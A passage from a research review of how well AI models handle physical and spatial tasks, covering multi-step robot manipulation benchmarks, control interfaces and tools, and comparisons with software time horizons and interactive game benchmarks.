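However, models rarely finished the task even after fixing their code. Of the 100 Calvin attempts by all ten models, 65 had at least one code error. In 62 of these, the model later produced a program that ran, but it completed all five instructions in only three. Another 30 attempts had no code errors and a clear record of progress, and 24 of those also failed. Coding errors use up rounds, but most attempts would probably have failed even without them.

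### Why five steps are much harder than one

If a task has n necessary steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. An agent that succeeds at 80% of steps will finish a five-step task about 33% of the time. To finish it 80% of the time, the agent needs a success rate of nearly 96% on each step.

The Calvin results fit this pattern. Of the 100 sequences, 60 reached the first goal, 40 the second, 25 the third, 18 the fourth and 9 the fifth. The success rate per step varied. It was 60% on the first step and 72% on the fourth, probably because the weakest models had dropped out by then, and it fell to 50% on the fifth. A constant rate of 62% per step would also have produced about nine complete sequences.

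The fall could be due to chance, since only 18 sequences reached the fifth step, or the last step may be harder because it starts from the state the earlier steps left, with fewer rounds remaining. The models also differed widely from one another, which the average doesn't show. Fable 5.1 reached the first goal in at least seven of its ten sequences and the third in none. GPT-6 Astra reached the third goal in seven sequences and finished three.

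*LADDER* (2026) measures this effect more directly by making a task longer while keeping the scene and the size of the objects the same. For example, "put the carrot on the plate" becomes "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate", and the longest tasks have ten placements. A trained robot policy that received the whole instruction at once succeeded 85% of the time with one placement, 27% with two and never with five. The policy had learned from short tasks, so some of this decline was due to the unfamiliar kind of instruction.

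A second system avoided that problem by using a vision-language model to split the instruction into single steps, pass them to the policy one at a time, and check a camera image after each attempt. It succeeded 80.2% of the time with one placement, 58.4% with two and 8.3% with five. If the steps had been independent, it would have succeeded 64% of the time with two placements and 33% with five, so assuming independence greatly overestimates success on the longer tasks. More time would have helped little, since successful attempts used only about half of the available time. Half of the failed attempts made no further progress after the first 28% of the time, often because the robot moved aimlessly without reaching the object.

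### What noticing an error changes

An agent that can repair its mistakes isn't bound by the simple formula. Suppose c is the chance that it notices a failed step and can still undo it, and that it then tries once more with the same chance of success. Each step now succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) × c × p.

An agent that completes each step with probability p = 0.8 and never repairs a failure finishes a five-step task 33% of the time. If it can repair half of its failures and retry those steps once (c = 0.5), this rises to 53%, and if it can do so for all of them (c = 1), to 82%. A model can therefore finish more than twice as many tasks without being any better at single steps. For c to be high, the agent must notice the error and the situation must still allow a second try.

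*LADDER* shows how much the assumption about the second try matters. Across tasks of all lengths, systems that split the instruction into steps succeeded 21.7% of the time without checking and 25.0% when a model checked the camera image. A version that used the simulator to detect exactly when each step had succeeded, and immediately retried failed steps, reached only 29.6%. It retried with the same policy, and a policy that can't reach an object the first time will often fail again. GPT-6 Astra, which chose each movement after seeing the result of the last one, succeeded in 62% of the tasks. It also had ready-made movements and exact depth measurements, so only part of the difference can come from better recovery.

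Checking with a camera nearly eliminated one type of failure, in which a system moves on before completing a step and never returns to it. Systems without the check skipped 33% to 43% of their assigned steps this way, compared with about 3% for systems with it. The mistake is the same as giving the command to sit and assuming it has been carried out, and looking at the result is often enough to catch it. The overall success rate rose only a little because the robots then got stuck on the steps they had previously skipped.

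Checks also raise false alarms. When *LADDER* tested models on still images, GPT-6 Astra correctly identified 86% of unfinished steps but also judged 29% of finished ones to be unfinished. An agent that mistakes a finished step for an unfinished one wastes time and may disturb an object already in the right place. Reviewing an answer can also introduce errors. When Huang and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 27B reconsider its answers to 18 spatial questions, it corrected one wrong answer but changed two correct answers to wrong ones.

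### Puzzles for robots

Many manipulation tasks are short or need little planning beyond the next movement. *Embodied Playground* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines physical work with puzzles that require planning ahead. The paper tests two models on 100 of its 410 simulated environments. The models control the robots by writing and running programs. GPT-6 Astra could also read selected facts from the simulator, such as object positions, so errors in visual perception are unlikely to explain most of its failures.

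Each task has four versions with slightly different starting conditions, such as a stiffer spring or dimmer light. The model gets two attempts at each version, and the second starts from scratch. The table shows how many versions each model solved on either attempt.

| Group | What the robot has to do | Versions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Hit targets with a spring launcher | 136 | 35 | 36 |
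| Tower | Move rings between pegs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle | 84 | 35 | 55 |
| Lock | Assemble or take apart an interlocking six-piece puzzle | 64 | 9 | 20 |
| Cube | Turn or solve a puzzle cube | 48 | 1 | 5 |
| Home | Tidy shelves, lay out tea things, stop a rolling orange | 68 | 11 | 17 |

With the five groups weighted equally, the published success rates are 19.9% for Astra and 35.9% for Opus. The counts in the table match Astra's rate but give about 32% for Opus, so the exact size of Opus's lead is uncertain.

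Tower of Hanoi separates planning from handling particularly well. The player moves rings one at a time and may never put a larger ring on a smaller one. With an ordinary two-fingered gripper, Astra solved 10 of 20 versions of the tasks that mainly test planning, some of which need 31 moves. It also solved 22 of 32 versions that varied physical conditions such as ring weight or peg height. With a more complex robotic hand, it solved only 3 of 32 versions. Six of the eight tasks need just one move, so working out which ring to move can't have been the difficulty.

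Astra failed completely at four types of task: solving a Rubik's cube, tidying a bookshelf, long household sequences, and handling the lock with robotic hands. Programs routinely work out the moves for a cube, but the robot also has to hold it, turn one layer at a time and stay within the constraints of a supporting fixture. Breaking those constraints was the most common problem in the cube group. The household sequences involve many conditions at once; preparing a shared writing desk has 13, including leaving a colleague's things where they are. Chen and colleagues give results by type only for Astra, but the cube group was also the hardest for Opus.

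These scores are weak evidence about the limits of physical reasoning. In 574 of Astra's 645 failed attempts, the agent had not received full information about a relevant rule or limit, such as the threshold at which contact counted as forbidden in the lock tasks. A violation also counts for the rest of the attempt, so some errors that would be recoverable in a workshop make the whole attempt fail. For example, someone who pressed too hard on a real lock would usually feel it and ease off.

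Astra solved 64 of the 400 task versions (16%) on its first attempt. When it started again on the remaining 336, it solved only 27 (8%). It solved 40 of the 100 tasks in at least one version but only nine in all four, so a single successful demonstration is a poor guide to whether the model can do the same job reliably.

### Fatal and recoverable errors

An error stops an agent from finishing a task if it can't be undone or if the agent never finds out about it. The table applies this test to the errors above. The middle column is partly a judgement, since no one has yet traced all of these errors through to the end of a task.

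| Error | Effect on the task | Do ordinary question-answering tests measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong receiving object | Recoverable while the object can still be moved | Partly, through questions about which object is meant |
| Losing a grasped object | Recoverable if it is undamaged and there is time | No |
| Mistaking an action for its result | Fatal if the agent stops or moves on without checking | Rarely |
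| Misjudging all distances by the same factor | Recoverable with one known length | Yes |
| Confusing another person's left and right | Probably fatal, since the result looks right to the agent | Yes |
| Breaking something or exceeding a hard limit | Fatal | Rarely |
| Writing a program that doesn't run | Recoverable, but uses up rounds | No, and it isn't a physical error |

The size of an error on a test is a poor guide to how much harm it does. If a robot's distance estimates are all off by 30%, the error is large, but a single measurement could correct most of it. A robot that wrongly believes it is already sitting down would lose few points on a spatial test, but it would end the task without sitting down.

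Question-answering tests could cover more of the physical errors that stop a model from finishing a task. *LADDER* already uses still images to test whether a model can tell a finished step from an unfinished one and keep track of where everything is. The best models split instructions into the right steps 93% of the time, but no model got the full state of a scene right more than 71% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra got it right 53% of the time.

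## How tools and control interfaces change the result

GPT-6 Astra did well on LADDER partly because of help from outside the model. Such help can come from the control interface or from tools like a depth sensor. A robot may therefore fail because of the model or only because of how the model is connected to the robot.

### The ladder of control

A model can move a robot dog across a room in four main ways. At the lowest level, it sets the force of each motor many times a second. It has to predict how each force will change the dog's speed and balance, and no other system corrects its mistakes.

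The model can instead write a program that sets the forces. For a pendulum balanced upright on a motor, the program can be a single line:

motor force = −k₁ × (angle from upright) − k₂ × (speed of falling).

When the pendulum leans right, the motor pushes left, and it pushes harder the faster the pendulum falls. The model has to understand the motion well enough to choose this rule and reasonable values for k₁ and k₂, but the program reacts to each wobble.

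A model can also train a controller by trial and error in a simulator. It writes a reward, which scores how good a movement is, and training searches for movements that score well. The model doesn't have to identify those movements itself, but it must predict what the reward will encourage. For example, rewarding only forward speed might train a simulated dog to dive onto its nose.

At the highest level of control, the model sends commands such as "forward at half a metre per second" to a pretrained policy, which handles the robot dog's balance and footwork. The model has to determine where the dog is and where it should go.

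Robot arms often use an intermediate level of control, where the model chooses a position for the gripper and ordinary software calculates the joint angles. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra did worse when it had to set the joint angles itself.

### Twelve models, six machines

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, tested six Claude models and six from other companies across the full range of control interfaces. The simulated machines were a pendulum, a hopping robot, a set of pinball flippers, a robot dog with 12 joints, a humanoid with 29, and a robot arm. A composite score, averaged over machines and tasks but excluding navigation, ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview.

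The same model could do well or badly depending on the interface. Opus 4.6 kept the dog balanced by setting motor forces but couldn't get it to stand up. GPT-5.4 was poor at controlling the dog's motors directly but wrote a good program for balancing it. GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a competent controller for the pinball flippers. Nearly all models did worse at training controllers than at writing programs. No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor.

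The newer Claude models were mostly no better than the older ones at their first attempt on the simple machines, but they did better on later attempts, after seeing what had gone wrong. A test that allowed only one attempt would have missed most of the newer models' advantage.

The robot arm had to do kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a plate on the stove. The models chose each small movement of the gripper after seeing new images and force readings. They succeeded in 0 to 5.5% of attempts, and Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes in 200 attempts. Opus 4.6 touched and grasped the right object more often than Mythos Preview but finished fewer tasks. The models succeeded far more often when they could direct a trained robot policy.

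Legged robots also need fast control. Balancing one takes about 83 commands a second, but without extended reasoning the models managed 0.2 to 0.4, or one every two and a half to five seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. An object dropped from 30 cm hits the floor in a quarter of a second, so a falling robot dog would be on the ground long before the next command arrived. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while a model chose its next action. They didn't need to do this for the arm, which stays put between commands. The results for direct control of the legged robots show what these models could do if they were much faster, and shouldn't be expected on a real robot.

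Writing programs for a real robot went much better. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees without robotics expertise formed two teams, one with Claude and one without, and programmed a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. On the four tasks that both teams completed, such as connecting to the camera, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361. In *Project Fetch* (2026), Ilie, Freeman and Troy later gave the job to Opus 4.7 alone, and it needed less than ten minutes. Its program got the dog behind the ball but couldn't push it back precisely, because that requires watching where the ball goes and adjusting the next push. The employees' programs had also failed at this, though people could do it with a hand-held controller.

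### Finding the way

Berman and colleagues also connected models to a trained walking policy for the robot dog and gave them eleven navigation tasks. The table's right-hand column is a judgement about what makes each task hard.

| What the robot dog has to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Walk to a table marked with a blue X, about 8 metres away | Judging direction and distance |
| Find a red ball hidden in a walled arena | Planning a search |
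| Visit colored circles in a given order | Remembering instructions |
| Follow markers to a goal, then return after they vanish | Keeping track of position |
| Get through a maze using only the forward camera | Keeping track of position |
| Reach a visible goal despite invisible walls | Replanning |
| Pass through gaps of different widths | Knowing the size of its body |
| Walk down an L-shaped hallway from a map, without a camera | Planning without feedback |
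| Patrol four points while its commands gradually go wrong | Noticing errors |
| Turn, then correct the turn if it fell short | Noticing errors |
| Explore an arena, then answer questions about its layout | Spatial memory |

Mythos Preview had the best average, 54 out of 100. None of the tasks requires the model to know how things fall or roll, and the walking policy handles balance, so most failures here are poor evidence about intuitive physics. They have more to do with spatial memory, self-location and planning.

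When a robot keeps walking into the same wall, it is hard to tell whether it is bad at making a new plan or has lost track of where it hit the wall. On the invisible-walls task, Opus 4.6 scored 15% and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored only 3%. A compass that gave the robot's heading in degrees raised the overall score of every model and setting tested, while a depth overlay made little difference or slightly lowered scores. The models therefore failed at least partly because they didn't know which way they were facing, which an inexpensive sensor can measure.

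The hallway task comes closest to pure planning, because the model has to give all its commands in advance. Practice runs helped every model, and Mythos Preview did well after just one. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a run, even with 20 practice runs. Not knowing how far the dog goes on each command probably doesn't fully explain this, since practice should teach a model that. But small errors add up when nothing corrects them, and most people would also struggle to cross a building blindfolded by following a list of steps. An agent that can see where it is going rarely needs to plan every movement in advance.

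Even with a camera, no model could steer a real robot dog once around the office corridors. Some missed a turn, and others wrongly concluded that they had turned into a corridor.

### The same model with different equipment

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra soon did far better than the models in Anthropic's study. In September 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*An Unexpected Robot Policy*) let it control two simulated arms in RoboDojo, a set of 42 tabletop tasks. Astra chose positions for the grippers, and ordinary software planned the movements. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, a better average than any of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of its attempts with the same interface, so the interface alone can't explain Astra's result.

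Astra succeeded in only 4% of attempts at precise work, while the best trained policy succeeded in 20%. Zhang and colleagues had to stop their tests on real robots because Astra's unsafe movements damaged the hardware. Some of these failures came from the equipment around the model rather than from limits of its physical understanding.

In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) kept Astra the same and changed only that equipment, one step at a time. The scores are out of 100 and include partial credit.

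| Setup (each row adds to the one above) | Score |
|---|---|
| Original interface, with images from the last two observations | 29.7 |
| All earlier images from the same attempt | 34.7 |
| A new look after at most 0.8 seconds of movement | 38.0 |
| Readings of finger position and force | 39.8 |
| Depth estimated from the camera images | 42.4 |
| Code for calculating positions, and no limit on the number of decisions | 50.3 |

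Each setup had only one run of 111 attempts, so the smaller steps may be due to chance. The last step combines two changes, and the study didn't measure their effects separately. Still, the whole gain came without any robot training.

The depth estimates were off by tens of centimetres, but they nearly always showed correctly which things were closer. That seems to have been enough to reduce the number of times the gripper closed on nothing, which fell from 41 to 16 in a subset of 42 attempts. When Astra could run code, it did so almost entirely for geometry, such as calculating a point's location in space from its position in two camera images.

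In the September test, Astra failed all 50 attempts to put three tubes into a rack, but in a later run with code it placed all three. A forecaster could easily have concluded from the September result that such work was beyond Astra. The later run used only one arrangement of the tubes, on which Astra had scored 40 with depth estimates alone.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving Astra named skills, such as "pick" and "handover", but its score fell from 38.0 to 34.6 and it dropped more objects. A tool helps when it supplies something the model lacks, and these skills only combined movements Astra could already make.

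With the best setup, Astra still scored below 50 on half of the tasks. The most common cause was a plan that didn't suit what the arm could do, which better measurements don't fix. In one task, a single arm can't turn a tile to the required angle and also put it in place, so it has to pass the tile to the other arm. Astra never did this unless it had seen a demonstration.

*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar gap between spatial reasoning and handling objects. Using the same interface, Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 69 to 83% on spatial tasks but only 39 to 47% on general manipulation, where the leading trained policies scored 63 to 66%. The paper attributes most of the manipulation failures to a poor understanding of how to handle particular objects. When told how to hold a pot, Astra took it by both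 handles and held it more steadily.

### Spatial problems with and without code

Tools can also make a model perform worse, even when there is no robot. In *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, Vira and Harris (April 2026) gave three models 285 spatial problems, once without tools and once with web search and the ability to run Python code. The table shows scores in percent, first without tools and then with them.

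| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 35 → 38 | 58 → 66 | 58 → 64 |
| Delaunay triangulation | 8 → 64 | 4 → 40 | 16 → 64 |
| Packing boxes | 69 → 53 | 96 → 75 | 33 → 44 |
| All planning tasks | 28 → 20 | 39 → 63 | 50 → 42 |
| Terrain levelling (one of the planning tasks) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Delaunay triangulation joins scattered points into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. Working it out by hand is tedious, but a standard function does it in one line of code, so the model only has to recognize the problem and call the function.

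No function solves the planning tasks so directly. Most of Gemini's gain on these tasks came from one puzzle, Hyper-Snake, where its score rose from 36% to 96% while the other two models got worse. In terrain levelling, a model must choose a series of explosions that leaves as much flat land as possible. It can't test a blast in the simulator, and no model solved any of these problems.

Some of the losses may be due to chance, since each model answered each problem only once per condition and there were only nine box-packing problems. But tools did change how the models failed. With tools, Sonnet more often gave up or returned an empty answer. With or without tools, all three models often produced solutions whose parts each looked right but that broke a rule for the whole. Code can check such a rule, but only if the model includes that check.

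### Measuring instead of judging

A robot can measure some of what a model would otherwise have to judge from a picture. In one JustRUA attempt, Astra commanded the gripper to close to 24% of its full opening, but the fingers stopped at 44% because something was between them. This showed that the robot was holding the tube.

*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds a control system around such measurements. A vision-language model proposes a few short movements, such as 12 mm forward, and predicts the result. Ordinary software carries them out and records what the robot did. If the readings show that the robot has lost its grip, they can be enough to determine the outcome without calling the model. Otherwise the model compares new images and readings with the goal, then continues, tries again or makes a new plan. The same model also monitors the robot during the movement and can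 cancel the remaining steps.

Li and colleagues had good reason not to rely on the model's judgement alone. They asked models whether a robot's last action had brought it closer to its goal, a yes-or-no question on which guessing would score 50%. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the small, fast model they used in most of their tests, was right 55% of the time. GPT-6 Astra was right 76% of the time, but it took almost nine seconds per question, while Qwen took about 0.3.

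MotorMind completed 67% of a set of LIBERO tasks with Qwen and 83% with the stronger GPT-6 Sol. Four trained robot policies completed none of these tasks without task-specific training, but three completed at least 98% with it. The task sets differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 0 to 5.5% in Anthropic's study, but they suggest that result isn't a fixed limit for models without robot training.

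Removing the model's check of the outcome lowered success from 67% to 60%, a difference of only a few attempts. Removing its ability to replan lowered success to 37%; detecting a failed step is of limited use if the model can't change its plan.

Neither version removed the robot's measurements. Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with Astra by hiding the difference between the movement it requested and the one that took place. Astra still completed eight of ten tasks, compared with nine before, but it needed 36 decisions per task instead of 17. The measurements prevented many wasted attempts, but they don't remove the problem of judgement. MotorMind's remaining failures still included many cases where the model declared a task complete too early.

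### Can a weakness be handed to a tool?

A model's poor judgement of distance need not limit a robot that can measure distances with a depth sensor. In Anthropic's study, Mythos Preview completed 6% of a subset of the arm tasks with the camera alone. When it could move a small red cross over the image and ask what was there and how far away it was, it completed 32%. Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a model by itself understates what it can do as part of a robotic system. On this view, a failed physics question predicts little about an agent's limits until we know which tools the agent will have.

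A model that has a tool still has to know when to use it and whether it worked. One of Anthropic's visual aids accurately marked the middle of the robot dog's camera image with a green cross. Opus 4.6 saw that a small trash can was to the left of the cross, wrongly concluded that the way was clear, and walked the dog into the can.

Supervising a trained policy requires the same kind of judgement. In Anthropic's study, a policy called MolmoAct proposed each movement of the arm, and the supervising model could accept, change or replace it. On the standard tasks, every model did worse as a supervisor than MolmoAct did alone. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it too often overruled good proposals. Berman and colleagues then made three new tasks that MolmoAct always failed alone. With Mythos Preview supervising, a significant share of the attempts succeeded.

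A simple formula shows why both results can occur. Suppose the policy is right with probability t. The model accepts right proposals with probability a and rejects wrong ones with probability r, and its own replacement works with probability m. The chance of success is then

ta + t(1 − a)m + (1 − t)rm.

Suppose a model judges a policy's proposals correctly 90% of the time (a = r = 0.9) and its replacements work 30% of the time (m = 0.3). It would lower the success rate of a policy that is right 90% of the time to 86%, but raise the success rate of one that is right half the time to 60%, and of one that is never right to 27%. A model can therefore do more harm by interfering with a better policy. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) also found that Astra's assistance could make a trained policy fail in cases it completed by itself.

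Sometimes the model has to build the tool first. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, models wrote software for a drone that had to find a person in an office and follow them. Methods for every part of the job already existed, and a team of people and coding agents had combined them into a working system. In its best runs, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat that system on four of the five parts. On the fifth, turning video of the office into a 3D model, it reached about 47% of the team's result.

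That weakness alone kept Fable 5 from flying the drone between rooms, and on one flight it steered into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. Good mapping methods exist, but Fable 5 hadn't managed to make one work. Since it could already do the other parts, a forecast based on these crashes could be out of date as soon as someone gave the model a good map.

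## Do physical failures carry over to software and games?

A coding agent never has to find a doorway or hold an egg, so weak intuitive physics can hurt its work only if it is a symptom of a broader problem, such as the missing world model that Marcus describes. If he is right, agents should keep doing badly on long computer projects until they have a stable representation of what they are working on.

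### Software tasks that take people a week

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how difficult a software task an agent can handle. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that task length is the time a human expert needs, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

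If a task takes an expert time t and the model's horizon is h, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t))).

The slope β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and it averaged about 0.6 on METR's original tasks. At that slope, a model with a 40-hour horizon has a 65% chance of completing a 20-hour task and an 80% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

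Horizons have grown quickly, while the same models have kept failing at spatial tasks that look easy.

| Model | Time horizon on software | A spatial result for the same model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | Got 33% of multi-room routes right, against 92% for people |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 12 hours | Scored 15% at steering a robot dog past invisible walls |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a work week | Got the full state of a scene right 53% of the time |

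The first horizon comes from METR and the second from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Faisal reports the third in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, and adds that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

Estimates of the longest horizons are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It has since added longer tasks, but the human completion times for most of these are estimates. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

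Two reanalyses suggest that the growth is real. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be 17 or 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's horizon was already past that range, so the easier gains there can't explain the roughly 17-fold growth since GPT-5.

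An agent that completes a week of software work half the time probably has a working model of something. The theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that even a mediocre agent needs fairly accurate expectations if its goals are long enough. If an agent achieves at least half of the best possible success rate on every goal of up to 101 steps (δ = 0.5, n = 101), an observer can use its choices to estimate the probability of a 50–50 event in its environment to within 10 percentage points.

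METR's averages don't meet the theorem's condition, which requires that success rate on every goal. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent like that may model some software well and other software poorly. This unevenness counts against the premise that a system has either one general world model or none.

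### Work that a computer can't check

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the results. Someone who shares Marcus's view could reply that practice on such tasks hides the lack of a world model, and that the lack will show in messier work.

METR's newer tasks offer some support. In one, models had to design tests of AI systems that METR could use in its research. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, though, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

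The gap is also large in ordinary work. Faisal describes calculations by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the time horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Estimates from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Real tasks depend on earlier conversations and unwritten habits, which METR's tasks deliberately leave out, so a newly hired person would show some of this gap too.

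The way models are trained is a simpler explanation for poor judgement than a missing world model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and math because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to check whether a research idea was worth pursuing, so judgement is harder to train this way.

A simulator can check a prediction of where a ball will land, so the explanation for weak judgement, that answers are hard to check, doesn't apply to weak ball tracking. The two weaknesses may be largely unrelated. If intensive training quickly improved models' physical predictions but left them poor at choosing research directions, that would be further evidence that the weaknesses are separate.

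### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's freelance work is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

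Freelancers write reports and clean up data, but they also animate logos, model furniture and draw floor plans. We can't tell from an overall score whether the visual projects are the ones that still fail. If half of the projects were visual and Fable 5.2 had failed all of those, it could still have reached 41.3% by succeeding at 83% of the others. It could also have done about as well on both kinds.

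The rise also doesn't show that agents can do without spatial skill, because better vision may have contributed to the higher score. Anthropic lists vision, coding and reasoning among the improvements in Fable 5.2, and says that the model and its counterpart, Mythos 5.2, designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing.

Even a breakdown by type of project would need careful interpretation, because not every failure is a spatial error. An animation project can fail because the agent put a wheel in the wrong place, but also because the client disliked the style or the file wouldn't open. A useful analysis would record the cause of each failure and then check whether the agent succeeded when given correct measurements or a finished 3D model.

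### Finding the right place on a screen

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine benchmarks and found that time horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through menus and web pages, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, math and science questions. The computer-use horizons were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind. That lag is consistent with the size of the gap, since a factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, which take almost two years at four months each.

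OSWorld, one of the benchmarks METR used, consists of simple tasks on a desktop computer. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* notes that people complete about 73% of them, with a median time of about 112 seconds. The best systems at the time scored a little over 40%, but that figure is now out of date.

OSWorld reports that inaccurate mouse clicks, which are spatial errors, accounted for 75% of the failures it examined. A model may know that it has to open the settings menu but click a few pixels to the left of it, and then the rest of its plan no longer matches the screen.

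Difficulty with clicking can't fully explain the short horizons, because agents had similarly short ones on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure as text and don't have to aim at a picture. They may also struggle to keep track of what each page does. The OSWorld horizon is only a rough estimate, because METR had just an overall score for each system and had to assume the slope β.

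Self-driving improved more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months for Tesla's system. But METR measured it differently, by how long the system drives between failures, and a car has to be far more reliable than an agent that succeeds half the time. The slower pace may reflect these differences rather than the difficulty of acting in the physical world.

Layout matters more in games such as Factorio, Minecraft and Pokémon. In Factorio, one robot arm facing the wrong way can cut off materials to every machine further down the line. A Minecraft player who can't find the way back to a base loses the supplies stored there, and a Pokémon player has to get through caves to reach the next town. An agent could understand the goal in each game and still fail by making a mistake about position.

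That kind of failure suggests a bottleneck in games with a map, but it is little evidence of how well an agent handles bookkeeping. If layout is the only problem, a list of coordinates or a marked map should be enough for the agent to build the factory.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests agents on small games that come without instructions. The agent has to try things to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and acquiring goals among the abilities the games require.

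A preview version of ARC-AGI-3 had six games with eight to ten levels each, and every level added something new. Agents were ranked by how many levels they completed, with the number of actions as a tiebreaker, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). In the final evaluation, an agent could take up to 96,000 steps per game. With so many steps, a program could get far by systematically trying actions and recording where each led, even with little understanding of the game.

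The full version, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced in March, measures how efficiently an agent acts compared with people, so trying everything is a poor strategy. The games rely on basic ideas that people acquire early, such as that the world contains objects, rather than on specialized knowledge.

People could solve all the ARC-AGI-3 environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from the same month, said that poor results on interactive tests suggested "fundamental gaps in adaptive exploration capabilities". It also described ARC-AGI-3 as a test of building a world model through exploration, so a near-zero score looked like good evidence for Marcus's view.

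Eight months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that he quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The March scores evidently did not reflect a permanent limit. An agent that wins unfamiliar games in few moves must be learning how they work, at least well enough to plan. The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores also shows that the setup around a model matters in a digital test, much as it does for robots. Some of the earlier failures may have been caused by the setup.

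These games are still much simpler than most workplaces. Each has a definite way to win, and an agent can quickly find out whether it has won. A company's old accounting system may contain a rule that applies only once a year, and breaking it may cause problems that appear months later.

### Changing one's mind about the rules

An agent can win a game without learning much about how it works in general. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, which tests what an agent has learned by letting it explore first and only then giving it a problem to solve. The paper compares the knowledge it tests for to a person's knowledge of their own kitchen, which lets them estimate when a covered pot will be done, notice that the knives have moved to another drawer, and plan a meal.

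Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and sandcastles. The agent can click on squares, press arrow keys, wait, or reset the world to its starting state. It earns no points while exploring and decides for itself when to stop. It then faces one of three kinds of problem:

- Part of a sequence is hidden, and the agent has to choose the missing part of the last image from six options.
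- One of the rules changes partway through, and the agent has to say when.
- The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

The 517 human participants did better on all three kinds of problem, and in every environment, than five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, o3, and a Qwen3 model. The models received each grid as text, with a color name for every square, so misreading a picture can't explain the difference.

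The size of the gap is uncertain because of how the study calculated the human score. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the score was the 80th percentile of their results, meant to represent an engaged participant. If only five of the twenty solved a problem, the human score would still be perfect. Each model had only one attempt. Using the average participant instead would have lowered the human score, but the average would have included some people who weren't trying.

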